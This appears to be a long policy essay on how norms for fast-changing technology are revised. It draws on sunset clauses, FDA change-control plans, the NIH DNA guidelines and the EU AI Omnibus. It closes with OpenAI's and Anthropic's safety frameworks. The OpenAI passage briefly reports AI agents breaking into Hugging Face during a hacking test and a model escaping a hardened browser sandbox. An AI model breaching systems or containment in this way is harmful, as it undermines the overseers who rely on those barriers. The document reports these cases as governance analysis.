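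Researchers found that review clauses were common but that agencies carried them out unevenly. Agencies did better when a statute set a specific interval, such as five years, than when it required review "periodically", partly because a court can enforce a date. Few of the statutes gave a reason for the interval. A 1980 law requires every agency to review, within ten years, rules that significantly affect many small businesses. Some officials called these reviews a box-ticking exercise, and none of them named the law as a main cause of better rules.

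Bennear and Wiener advise reviewing more often when conditions change fast, and less often when reviews are costly. A simple model makes the trade-off clearer. Suppose a norm fits perfectly just after a review, and the yearly cost of its misfit then grows by g every year. A review costs C, including the cost of the uncertainty it causes. If T years pass between reviews, the average yearly cost is

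C/T + gT/2

which is lowest when T = √(2C/g). If C is £9 million and g is £2 million, the best interval is three years. If the technology starts changing four times as fast, g rises to £8 million and the best interval falls to eighteen months. The rate of change has quadrupled, but the number of reviews should only double. The model also assumes that every review ends in a complete repair, which the American record gives little reason to expect. The Regulatory Review's *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (2021) adds that periodic review is not worthwhile for every rule.

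### Expiry dates

If officials ignore reviews, legislators can put pressure on them by giving the norm an expiry date, or sunset clause. The norm then lapses unless somebody renews it, so the people who want to keep it have to act, rather than those who want to end it.

Canada has required regular revision of its banking law since the nineteenth century. Governing's *Closing the Policy Lag in Changing and Challenging Times* praises the first Bank Act for including this requirement so that lawmakers would treat the law as a prototype and learn from how people responded. On this view, a permanent law rewards companies for investing in ways around it. Canadian banks must regularly take part in a debate about their rules, although Parliament has postponed the law's expiry date more than once.

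A useful norm that expires unless renewed can be lost through inattention or deadlock. American rules on protecting dangerous chemicals from terrorists covered more than 3,000 sites until July 2023, when Congress failed to renew the authority for them. The House of Representatives had voted for an extension, but one senator's objection blocked quick passage in the Senate. Hardly anyone had shown that the rules no longer served their purpose.

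Officials may also reject an expiry date as too strong a threat. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours lighter regulation, describes a rule that the US health department adopted in January 2021, under which the department's regulations would expire if it did not review them on time. A new administration argued that the reviews would cost too much and take staff away from other work, and withdrew the rule in 2022 before it took effect. For a safety norm, it may be better to require a vote on a fixed date and keep the norm in force until legislators decide.

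### Conditional duties and changes approved in advance

Legislators can also avoid later revisions by writing the future change into the norm as a conditional duty, which takes effect when a stated event occurs. For example, a law might require an electricity company to bring back its human operators if the AI system running the grid fails more than twice in a year. After a third failure the company has a new duty, but in input/output logic the norm is the same and only the facts have changed. Frontier safety frameworks, the policies in which AI developers tie safeguards to their models' capabilities, consist largely of conditional duties.

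It is hard to choose a condition and to measure whether it has been met. Kolt and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model solved over 25 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, when earlier models had solved 2 percent. That was OpenAI's own figure for an early version. When Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, later tested the released version, the model solved about 10 percent. If a duty had applied to models scoring above 20 percent, whether it covered o3 would have depended on whose test counted. The jump from 2 percent would also have left little time to prepare. By September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, the best model had solved nearly all the problems in the hardest part of the set, so scores on that part no longer distinguished the leading models.

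People can also deliberately avoid meeting a condition. Reuel and Undheim expect developers to experiment around the 10²⁵ threshold and split models into separate products that each stay below it. *Some Considerations in The Design of Adaptive Policies* (Morgan, 2018) recommends having a "red team" think like the companies and look for such tricks before a rule takes effect.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has another way of writing change into a norm. Manufacturers often want to retrain the AI software in medical devices on new data, but they normally have to ask the FDA again before selling a significantly changed device. Since December 2022, US law has let the agency approve a plan for future changes together with the device. In this "predetermined change control plan", the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits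 and risks.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for strokes in brain scans. Its plan could let it retrain the software on scans from new machines and release the new version to hospitals without another application, provided that version still finds at least 90 percent of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. If the software is approved only for adults, the company must go back to the FDA before extending its use to children. Gutierrez counted medical algorithms that keep learning after approval as a gap in the law, but a plan like this lets them keep learning within limits.

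The plan covers only changes the company foresaw, so it helps least with surprises. The company also first decides whether a change falls within the plan, and it has a commercial reason to say yes. The tests can also become less reliable. If engineers keep adjusting the software until it passes on the same 1,000 scans, it may perform well on those scans but be mediocre in hospitals. A regulator can reduce this risk by requiring fresh test data and monitoring the software's performance in use, but this takes back some of the time saved by approving changes in advance.

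### The rules for recombinant DNA

Genetic engineering has the longest record of partial revisions to a technology's rules. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of American biomedical research, issued guidelines for recombinant DNA experiments. The guidelines graded laboratories from P1, an ordinary laboratory where staff work carefully, to P4, a sealed one with airlocks. They set the level required for different kinds of experiment and prohibited six kinds, including making bacteria that produce dangerous toxins and releasing engineered organisms into the environment.

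The NIH published at least nine revised versions of its recombinant DNA guidelines between December 1978 and May 1986, and nearly all of them loosened the rules. In 1976 a scientist needed a P3 laboratory, with controlled air flow and restricted access, to put random pieces of mouse DNA into the usual laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*. By the early 1980s an ordinary laboratory was enough, and most experiments with that strain were exempt from the detailed rules. In 1982 the NIH replaced the remaining prohibitions with a requirement for special approval.

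The NIH had evidence for doing so. In 1977, infection specialists concluded that the laboratory strain was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, even with foreign DNA in it. In 1979, Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues published an experiment that tested a feared outcome. They put the DNA of a mouse virus into the bacteria, exposed mice to them, and found that the bacteria almost never passed on the infection. The NIH could compare this result with the assumptions behind the containment levels.

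Other parts of the guidelines stayed the same. Institutions that took NIH money still had to match their precautions to the risk of each experiment, and a local biosafety committee still had to oversee the work. In 1981 the biologists David Baltimore and Allan Campbell proposed making the whole system voluntary. The NIH's advisory committee rejected this in 1982, although it had agreed to relax most of the detailed rules. Because these requirements stayed in place, the NIH could extend them to new techniques. It added synthetic DNA in 2013 and, in 2024, tightened the rules for gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population.

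Congress considered more than a dozen bills on the subject in 1977 and 1978 but passed none. If it had written the 1976 levels into a statute, scientists might have waited much longer for relief. But the NIH could revise the guidelines easily partly because they bound only people it funded, and private companies followed them voluntarily. The early revisions also reduced burdens, so most of the people affected welcomed them. The particle limits are better evidence that an agency can tighten a lower layer despite resistance.

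### Who controls the lower layers

Many scholars want to make AI law more adaptive. Reuel and Undheim propose binding minimum requirements that officials keep improving with help from companies, researchers and the public. Georgetown Law (2025) calls for giving regulators of digital systems more room to experiment and better ways to oversee companies. All such proposals move decisions from legislators to officials and experts, which raises the question of who gave these officials and experts the authority to decide.

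One objection to delegation is that nobody elected the officials who use the power. A vote on the AI Act's threshold could decide whether dozens of companies have to test their models, and citizens are unlikely to hear about it. Defenders can answer that elected legislators chose the duties and the limits of the delegated power. The EU's treaties allow the Commission to change only the "non-essential elements" of a law in this way. Article 97 of the AI Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, lets Parliament or the Council take the power back at any time, although measures already in force stay valid. The power also runs for five years at a time and renews automatically unless either body objects.

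These controls are weaker in practice than they look. Parliament can reject a delegated act but cannot rewrite it, and rejection requires a majority of all members, present or not. Few members have the time or knowledge to argue about training computation. The word "non-essential" is also open to interpretation. Few would object if the Commission raised the threshold from 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁵, but raising it to 10³⁰ would in effect repeal the duties. A legislature could reduce this problem by setting a range within which officials may change a number, and requiring a new law for anything outside it. Revisions would be slower once a technology outgrew the range, because they would have to wait for the legislature.

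The other objection is that industry may capture the process, so that officials come to serve the companies they regulate. Reuel and Undheim acknowledge this risk in adaptive governance and note that the companies building advanced AI hold much of the knowledge about it. Frequent technical revisions also favour whoever can pay staff to attend every meeting. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained in 2025 that model developers had been given privileged access to the drafting of the AI Act's code of practice.

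McCray and colleagues found a partial remedy in all five of the successful programmes they studied, which separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide whether to change the rule. The clearest case is American aviation. After cargo doors on DC-10 airliners failed in flight, critics alleged that the manufacturer, the aviation regulator and the White House had resisted the accident investigators' recommendations. Congress responded in 1975 by making the investigators independent of the transport department. They can only recommend changes, but the authorities had carried out more than 80 percent of their recommendations across all forms of transport.

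This separation protects the evidence only as long as the assessors are hard to remove. For air pollution, a committee of outside scientists checks the EPA's summary of the research. New agency leaders dismissed the whole committee in 2021 and again in 2025, each time after a change of president. If every number were kept in a statute, more people would be watching when one changed, but companies could still lobby legislators to change it.

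Adaptive rules also depend on being able to correct mistakes. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Making Good Use of Adaptive Management* advises against adaptive management when a decision happens only once or has an irreversible outcome. If an AI developer publishes a dangerous model because the threshold was too high, lowering it later will not recall the copies. Where such a mistake is possible, it makes sense to start with a strict threshold and relax it as evidence arrives, as the NIH did. The companies bound by a strict threshold will push to relax it, whereas people who might be harmed by a lax one often don't know they are at risk.

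## How can norms that keep changing still guide those who must follow them?

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), Lon Fuller imagines a King Rex who tries to reform his country's law and fails in eight ways. At one point Rex produces a code that is clear, consistent and possible to obey, but drafting it has taken so long that it is already out of date. He then amends it every day, and his subjects protest that such a law is worse than none. Adaptive rules for a fast-moving technology could cause the same problem. If officials can change a threshold within months, a company that needs most of a year to comply may never catch up.

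### What people need in order to follow the law

*Legal Certainty and Principles of Proper Law Making* (Popelier, 2000) lists eight conditions that Fuller drew from the failures of his fictional king, Rex. Laws should be general, published, clear, consistent and possible to obey. They should not be retroactive or change too often, and officials should follow them. Publication, constancy and the ban on retroactivity matter most when lawmakers keep revising norms.

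Fuller thought that retroactive laws and constantly changing laws do similar damage, since both upset plans that people made relying on the law. Suppose a company trains a model in March, and a law passed in June retroactively forbids such training from January. The company could not have complied. If it had instead bought testing equipment in March to meet a rule that the legislature repealed in June, it would have complied but wasted its money.

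The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave a simpler reason for conditions like Fuller's in *The Rule of Law and Its Virtue* (1977). Law must be able to guide people's behaviour, so they must be able to find out what it is and act on it. They need this for long-term plans as well as immediate decisions. A new business, for example, may depend on tax law for years before it makes a profit. Raz compared this quality of law to the sharpness of a knife, which helps it cut well whatever its use. A cruel law can also guide people well, so his conditions help to decide whether people can follow a norm, but not whether the norm is good.

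The Rule of Law Education Centre's *Rule of Law Lectures* explain that legal systems meet such conditions only to some degree, and that the conditions can conflict. They also observe that complaints about retroactive law are often about unstable law, and give Australian taxes on retirement savings as an example. Somebody who has saved for thirty years because withdrawals would be lightly taxed will feel cheated by a higher tax on future withdrawals. The new tax isn't retroactive, but it comes too late for the saver to plan differently.

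Courts give limited protection to people who must follow changing rules. According to Popelier, an older doctrine protected what a person had already acquired, whereas the modern European one protects the ability to make plans and carry them out. Belgium's constitutional court lets lawmakers disrupt people's ability to foresee the legal consequences of their actions only with an objective and reasonable justification. The European Court of Human Rights asks whether people could foresee those consequences to a reasonable degree, with professional advice if necessary. By that test, a large AI developer with a legal department should probably be able to cope with more changes than a shopkeeper who uses its chatbot.

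### What has to stay the same

Raz also explained how law can change often and still guide people. Many legal orders, such as a police officer's signals to traffic, are short-lived. They don't make a driver's life unpredictable, because stable general rules determine who may give such orders and for what purposes.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart described secondary rules that include rules of change, which determine who can alter the law and how, and a rule of recognition, by which people identify what counts as law. He thought that a society without rules of change could not deliberately adapt its customs and would have to wait for them to shift slowly. Rules of change also help the people who must follow a norm, because they limit who can change it and how suddenly.

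A railway timetable can guide commuters even though it keeps changing. British train companies make their main timetable changes in May and December. A commuter cannot know whether the 8.14 will still run next year, but knows when it might disappear and where to check. If the companies changed the timetable on random mornings, commuters would be worse off even if there were fewer changes.

A legislature can change some norms and still guide those who follow them, but it needs to keep the aims and the procedure for change stable and give enough notice. An AI developer in Europe cannot know what the threshold for "systemic risk" will be in 2029, but it knows that the Commission can amend the threshold only by a delegated act, so a change should not come without warning. If the aim is still to have powerful models examined, a team hired to evaluate the developer's models will be useful under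 almost any threshold. Layered norms, which separate aims from technical details, make such planning easier.

Muchmore (2016), in *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, argues that uncertainty about what the law will require in future differs in kind from uncertainty about how the present law applies. A developer unsure whether today's law covers its model can ask the regulator, but nobody can tell it what a future parliament will decide. Muchmore also suggests that large swings between certainty and uncertainty are likely to be worse than steady, moderate uncertainty. That favours small changes on a regular schedule over long periods without change followed by an overhaul.

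A legislature can also change the procedure itself. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act removed some of the Commission's powers to adopt detailed measures and added others. Those who must follow the rules can rely on a procedure only as far as legislators usually leave it unchanged.

### How much time compliance takes

Suppose that a company needs nine months to comply with a new duty, because it has to hire staff, build tests and change its product. If the legislature replaces the duty after twelve months, the company has a settled rule that it has fully implemented for only three of them, or 25 percent of the time. In general, if compliance takes L months and a duty lasts T months, the share is

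1 − L/T

as long as T is greater than L. If the legislature replaces every duty every six months, the company never finishes.

| How the law changes | How long each duty lasts | Average share settled and implemented | Share at the worst moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every duty changes every 12 months | 12 months | 25% | None |
| Every duty changes every 36 months | 36 months | 75% | None |
| A third of the duties change each year | 36 months | 75% | Two-thirds |

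In the last row, a third of the duties are in transition for nine months of each year, and all are settled for the other three. The average share in transition is the same as when all the duties change together every three years, but the company always knows most of what it has to do, and its compliance staff have steady work instead of a crisis every third year. The legislature can also correct part of the law every year. However, the model assumes that the duties are independent. If one year's change rewrites a definition that all the duties use, they are all in transition at once.

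The legislature can protect the company by publishing a duty nine months before it takes effect. The company can then prepare without breaking the law, but the risk that prompted the duty remains unaddressed in the meantime. Suppose the duty would prevent £2 million of harm a month, and companies could comply in four months if they spent an extra £5 million on contractors. Cutting the notice from nine months to four would prevent £10 million of harm, which would justify the expense.

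Eliminating the notice period would help only if companies could suspend the dangerous activity while they prepared. Otherwise they would spend four months breaking a law they could not yet obey. This is a reason to give companies less notice when they must stop doing something than when they must build something.

### Principles that need fewer revisions

Lawmakers could also write broad principles that they seldom have to change. John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, developed this idea in *Rules and Principles* (2002) and applied it to tax in *Making tax law more certain*. He accepts that precise rules give certainty in simple, stable fields, but for complex, changing ones he recommends enacting a few binding principles, including one against tax avoidance, and adding detailed rules for common transactions as worked examples. If a rule and a principle conflict, the principle prevails.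 A scheme that satisfied every detailed rule would still fail if its whole point was to avoid tax, and Parliament would not have to pass another rule to close the loophole.

The evidence that broad norms can be more certain than precise ones comes from nursing homes. In 1987 Australia introduced 31 broad standards for them, including that a home should be "homelike" and that staff should respect residents' dignity. Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, write that they expected these standards to be hopelessly unreliable. In most American states, inspectors were checking more than a thousand federal and state regulations, because industry, campaigners and lawyers had all pressed for greater precision.

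To test the Australian standards, two experienced nurses divided about 50 homes between them. In each home, one nurse did her own inspection at the same time as the official team, without discussing the standards with it. When she and the team then compared ratings, they had independently agreed on the "homelike" standard in 88 percent of homes. American researchers had also sent two teams to the same homes.

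| Place | Homes | Time between inspections | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 20 | About a month | Share of all cited violations that both teams cited | 8% |
| Tennessee | 21 | One day | Share of the first team's citations that the second team also made | 25% |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | None | Share of all cited violations that both teams cited | 58% |
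| New South Wales and Victoria | About 50 | None | Reliability of a home's total score, where 1 is perfect | 0.93 |

The Australian figure rose to 0.96 after the raters had conferred.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite watched inspectors at work in both countries to find out why. No American team could keep a thousand regulations in mind. Inspectors formed an overall impression of what was wrong, then searched for a regulation under which to cite it, and might find one, three or none. An inspector in the Midwest said they used a tenth of the state's regulations repeatedly and never used most of them. Adding regulations to limit inspectors' discretion had therefore increased it. Australian teams could go through all 31 standards one by one and discuss the evidence for each.

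The gap is probably smaller than the table suggests, because the figures measure different things. Suppose two teams check 100 rules and each cites ten violations, five of them the same. They agree on 90 of the 100 rules but on only five of the 15 violations that either cited, which is 33 percent. The American studies counted agreement the second way. Braithwaite and Braithwaite reply that Australian raters agreed just as often when a home had failed a standard as when it had met it, which answers part of this objection. But the best American result also came from the only American study in which both teams visited together, as they did in Australia.

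They admit other weaknesses. A single nurse did the work of a team in each home, though they expected this to lower agreement, and they suspected that inspectors in different states read the standards differently. Their conclusion about the United States has held up better. Harkins reviewed studies since the 1990s and found that American inspection results are still unreliable.

Directors of nursing could tell what a vague standard required of them. When 410 directors rated their own nursing homes soon after an inspection, their ratings matched the inspectors' 92 percent of the time on average. But 93 percent of Australia's directors had attended a course on the standards, and the industry had helped negotiate them. Words like "homelike" were clear because people had spent years agreeing on their meaning.

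Many legal theorists still think that rules guide better. Raz wrote in 1972 that lawmakers should use rules as much as possible because they are more certain. Raban (2010) replies in *The Fallacy of Legal Certainty* that this confuses what lawyers can predict with what everybody else expects. In a Californian case, a contractor repairing a power company's turbine had promised to cover damage to "property", and then damaged the turbine. Under the traditional rule, a court would have applied the plain words and made the contractor pay. The California Supreme Court instead let the contractor present evidence for its claim that both sides had meant only other people's property. If they had meant that, the vaguer approach gave them more certainty. But a bank that later relied on the written contract would have preferred the strict rule, since it could not have known what the parties had privately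 understood.

A short principle can also hide complexity instead of removing it. Australian tax law defines ordinary income as "income according to ordinary concepts". Robert French, then chief justice, joked about this apparent simplicity in a 2013 speech published by the High Court. According to the bill's official explanation, courts had developed principles for deciding what ordinary income is, but no complete set of rules. A taxpayer who reads only the statute therefore learns little about what counts as ordinary income.

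Another danger of principles is that, in a changing field, what they require can change without notice. Suppose a law simply required AI developers to test their models "adequately". Legislators might not need to amend it for twenty years, but inspectors would expect more each year as testing improved. Each new expectation would work like a revision with no published text or starting date, and an inspector could apply it to a model released the year before. If legislators choose principles to avoid frequent amendments, they still need to make regulators publish their current expectations and give notice before raising them.

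### Ways to soften a change

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Act amendment usually called the AI Omnibus, contains most of the tools that lawmakers use to help people and companies adjust when rules change. The simplest is a transition period. Companies whose systems generate synthetic images or text must mark the output as artificial from 2 August 2026, but those with a system already on the market have until 2 December. The Omnibus also bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Legislators published that ban on 24 July and it takes effect on 2 December, so companies have a little over four months to comply. The seller of an app made for this purpose could comply in a day by withdrawing it, but a company with a general image generator has more to do because it must add reasonable safeguards against such use.

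Lawmakers can also exempt products that are already on sale. Under the AI Act, most high-risk systems that reach the market before the high-risk duties apply are exempt until somebody significantly changes their design. This protects manufacturers that designed their products under the old law, but it also rewards companies for rushing, because a company that sells a single unit before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. Many AI products will lose the exemption because companies update them often, but a company could also delay a useful safety improvement to keep it.

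A safe harbour is a published way of complying that the authorities undertake to accept. In EU product law, a company that follows an official technical standard, or "harmonised standard", is presumed to meet the legal requirement. The requirement can then stay broad while the company gets the certainty of a precise rule. In Braithwaite's scheme, by contrast, following a worked example is no defence for someone who violates the principle behind it.

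Official guidance explains how the authorities interpret a norm. It is usually not binding, and it helps companies only if it arrives before they have to act. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft when the Omnibus appeared, nine days before the original deadline. A document on how to monitor high-risk systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first postponed duties apply.

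People also need to find the current text. Lord Diplock, a British judge quoted in *What is the Law?*, thought that citizens should be able to find out the rules from public sources, or "more realistically" that a competent lawyer should. Either would find the Omnibus hard to use on its own, because much of it consists of instructions to replace one point of one paragraph in another law. A consolidated text incorporates those changes into the law being amended. It should carry a date, because a court in 2029 may have to judge what a company did in 2026. The Federal Court of Australia's *Lawyers and Legislation* describes lawyers' growing concern about finding a statute as it stood on a particular day, which it attributes largely to the volume of legislation and the frequency of amendment. Cormacain (2018), in a thesis on drafting, wants every law to have a clear start and stop date.

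Published reasons help people predict the next change. The Omnibus explains that its high-risk deadlines moved because technical standards and national authorities were late. Companies can therefore follow the standards' progress to judge whether the deadlines might move again. Without a stated reason, they might have concluded that European legislators no longer cared about the risks.

### The postponed deadline

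The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and gave companies two years to prepare for most of its high-risk duties. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties were due to apply. It moved the date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as recruitment and credit assessment (National Law Review, 2026). For AI built into products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

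Two hypothetical companies each planned to launch new recruitment software on 2 August 2026, the day the duties were due to apply. If compliance took nine months, they had to start by 2 November 2025. The first company started on time, while the second did nothing. The Commission did not propose the postponement until 19 November, and companies could not rely on it until legislators had agreed.

Without the postponement, the second company would have had to delay its launch or break the law. Instead, it could release its software on schedule without meeting the high-risk requirements, and it can continue to sell the same design after December 2027. The first company bore costs that its competitor avoided. Its records and tests may still reassure customers and will be useful when it changes its design. But it had to prepare without the official standards, and may have to redo some of the work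 once they are published.

The second company may reasonably have waited for the standards instead of guessing what they would contain. The European Union gave the wait for standards as a main reason for the delay, adding that keeping the old date risked raising costs significantly. In Fuller's terms, legislators gave up some constancy to avoid demanding what many companies could not yet do. They could have kept the date and quietly told officials not to enforce it, but then official practice would have differed from the published law, which is another of Rex's failures.

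The legislators' worst mistake was deciding so late. The standards were already behind schedule in 2025. If legislators had postponed the duties before that November, both companies would have known the date before they had to start work. They could also have helped the first company by promising that anyone who had made a reasonable attempt to comply would get extra time to adapt once the standards appeared.

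Late postponements also give companies a reason to wait. Suppose early preparation wastes €100,000 if the deadline moves, while being unprepared costs €400,000 if it doesn't. Waiting is cheaper on average only if the probability of another postponement is above 80 percent. Few companies would have estimated it that high in 2024, but more may do so before December 2027. If most of them wait, legislators will again face an industry that is not ready.

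Planning around proposals would be just as risky. The Commission had proposed that companies should no longer have to register systems they had themselves assessed as not high-risk. That proposal was dropped in the negotiations, as the law firm Freshfields (2026) points out, so companies must still register these systems, though with less paperwork. The Commission had also wanted the duties for recruitment software to start six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date. Legislators chose a fixed date instead, which is easier to plan for. But a company that needs nine months to prepare and wants to follow the standards must have them by the beginning of March 2027, and the Omnibus says only that the Commission should have the supporting measures ready "in due time".

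The people whom the duties protect may complain instead that the delay leaves them with less protection. An applicant rejected by new recruitment software in Europe can still rely on discrimination and data-protection law. But the specific requirements on testing, records and human oversight will not apply until December 2027, sixteen months later than first planned, and the wait is longer if the employer uses an exempt system.

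### What legal change costs

There is little evidence on how much these changes cost. The Omnibus calls the burden of compliance "heavier than expected" but gives no figure. In *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026), the law firm Garrigues expects that many organisations will have to revisit their compliance plans. This is surely true, although law firms have a financial interest in such work.

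Economists have mostly studied uncertainty about policy rather than the cost of adapting to a particular change. In *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (2016), Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis built an index by counting newspaper articles that mentioned uncertain economic policy. They found that high uncertainty was associated with lower investment and employment in industries that depend heavily on government, such as defence and health care. This fits the idea that companies wait until they know the rules before spending money they cannot recover. But the index also covers taxes, budgets and elections, and uncertainty tends to rise when the economy is in trouble for other reasons.

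Muchmore cites a 2011 US Treasury paper in which the economist Jan Eberly called it a misconception that uncertainty about proposed regulations was holding back investment and jobs. The Treasury was part of an administration that was writing many of those regulations, so it had an interest in that conclusion, just as businesses that oppose regulations have an interest in the opposite one.

Muchmore warns that arguments for legal certainty are often arguments about who should gain and who should lose. Both recruitment companies could have appealed to certainty in the summer of 2026. The first could have asked legislators to keep the date they had announced two years before, and the second could have asked them not to impose duties while nobody knew what the standards would require. The Omnibus cites "legal certainty" as the reason for entering into force three days after publication. It did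 remove real doubt about what the law would be on 2 August, but legislators had created that doubt by spending the previous eight months considering whether to change the law.

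## What if those bound by a norm can revise it themselves?

European companies selling recruitment software had to wait for legislators to postpone their deadline, but the companies that build the most advanced AI models can postpone some of their duties themselves because they wrote them. Since 2023 several have published frontier safety frameworks, which tie safeguards to their models' capabilities. Each framework applies to the company that wrote it, and that company can revise it and usually judges whether it has complied.

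Most duties in these frameworks require little of a company until its model reaches a threshold. By then the company has spent a great deal on the model, customers are waiting, and rivals may be about to release something similar. The company is therefore most tempted to revise the norm just when the norm is about to constrain it.

### Why a sincere promise may not last

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if its makers will want to abandon it when the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a government that wants no houses on a flood plain and announces that it will never build flood defences there. If people believed the announcement, they would build elsewhere. But if houses were built there anyway, the government would rather protect them than let them flood. People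 who foresee this build on the plain.

Suppose an AI developer promises to pause if a model becomes dangerous before its safeguards are ready. The company puts the chance of this at 20 percent and the cost of a pause at £500 million, so the promise has an expected cost of £100 million. It expects the promise to earn goodwill worth £150 million from customers, staff and regulators, which makes it worthwhile. Three years later, a model does become dangerous before its safeguards are ready. The pause will now certainly cost £500 million, and the company has already enjoyed the goodwill. If breaking the promise would cost it only £300 million in lost trust, the company will rewrite the promise, even if it made that promise sincerely.

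Outsiders who can make this calculation have little reason to offer the goodwill. A company that wants to be believed should therefore make its promise hard to break, for instance by giving someone else a veto over changes. The calculation leaves out the harm that the model might do, which a responsible company would also count. But the company may persuade itself that pausing would prevent little harm if its rivals carried on.

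Revising a norm because of something learned since it was written is different. A company that discovers that one of its safety tests is worthless has a new reason to revise, whereas the company in the example always knew that a pause would be expensive.

### OpenAI names its first Critical model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

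In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a different and still unreleased model, had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra as OpenAI's first Critical model. During expert tests, Astra had escaped a hardened browser's sandbox, the barrier meant to contain hostile code, and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI initially limited the model's advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow.

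The designation applied an existing norm. OpenAI had published the criteria in April 2025, and only the facts about Astra were new. Applying them also brought delays and higher computing costs. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and did not restart its largest run until 28 August. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

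The Hugging Face break-in helps explain why OpenAI followed the norm, since ignoring the threshold afterward would have damaged trust in the company far more than in a quiet year. The label may also have had some commercial value, because customers could learn from it how capable the model was.

The norm also had a large gap, because in 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified safeguards for Critical models. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI therefore had to decide which safeguards would be sufficient while Astra was waiting for release, and it then judged that its own were sufficient. In a test of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for OpenAI's previous model. That is a clear improvement, but the framework set no minimum refusal rate. An early critique, *OpenAI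 rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had said that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards left out the level of assurance they should provide.

Whether OpenAI halted development is also debatable, because smaller-scale work on Astra continued in August under the stricter controls. If those controls counted as specified safeguards, OpenAI kept its promise; otherwise, it should have stopped all development as soon as the model was Critical. OpenAI could choose either interpretation without approval from a court or regulator.

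On 18 August OpenAI had promised to revise the framework to cover training and deployment together. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company required safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. It had also held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because meeting the company's safety standards required more time. These changes made the rules stricter, at least for a while, and put OpenAI at some disadvantage. But the reviewers of such decisions are an internal advisory group and a committee of the board of OpenAI's parent foundation.

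### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic reaffirmed its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

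The old promise was less absolute than this sounds. If a model needed the third level of safeguards before they were ready, Anthropic's 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to reduce the interim risk to acceptable levels, possibly without a pause. A footnote also let Anthropic consider lowering its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

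On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic declined to commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally. It now promises to delay development in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. Such a model could, for example, compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

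If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own protections match theirs.

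Suppose that Anthropic and three rivals are all about to build highly capable models, and that two of the rivals are careful but the third is reckless. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not every competitor is careful. Anthropic therefore has no duty to delay, even though only one rival is reckless.

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that safety depends on the whole industry. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In a post accompanying the new policy, Anthropic (2026) added three more specific reasons. First, its tests often could not establish whether a model had passed a threshold. Second, governments had acted slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a single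 company might be unable to implement some safeguards. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic could have kept the old wording and defined the higher levels so leniently that it would easily meet them. It rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit. Revising the policy openly was more honest than interpreting it misleadingly, and it let outsiders see what had changed.

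Critics reply that a company that meant to bind itself only if others did the same should have written the policy that way from the start. The footnote partly answers them. But Anthropic already had an exit for the case where a rival went ahead unsafely, and it removed the general duty before it needed that exit. It admitted in version 3.0 that the harmful race it described "has not yet arisen".

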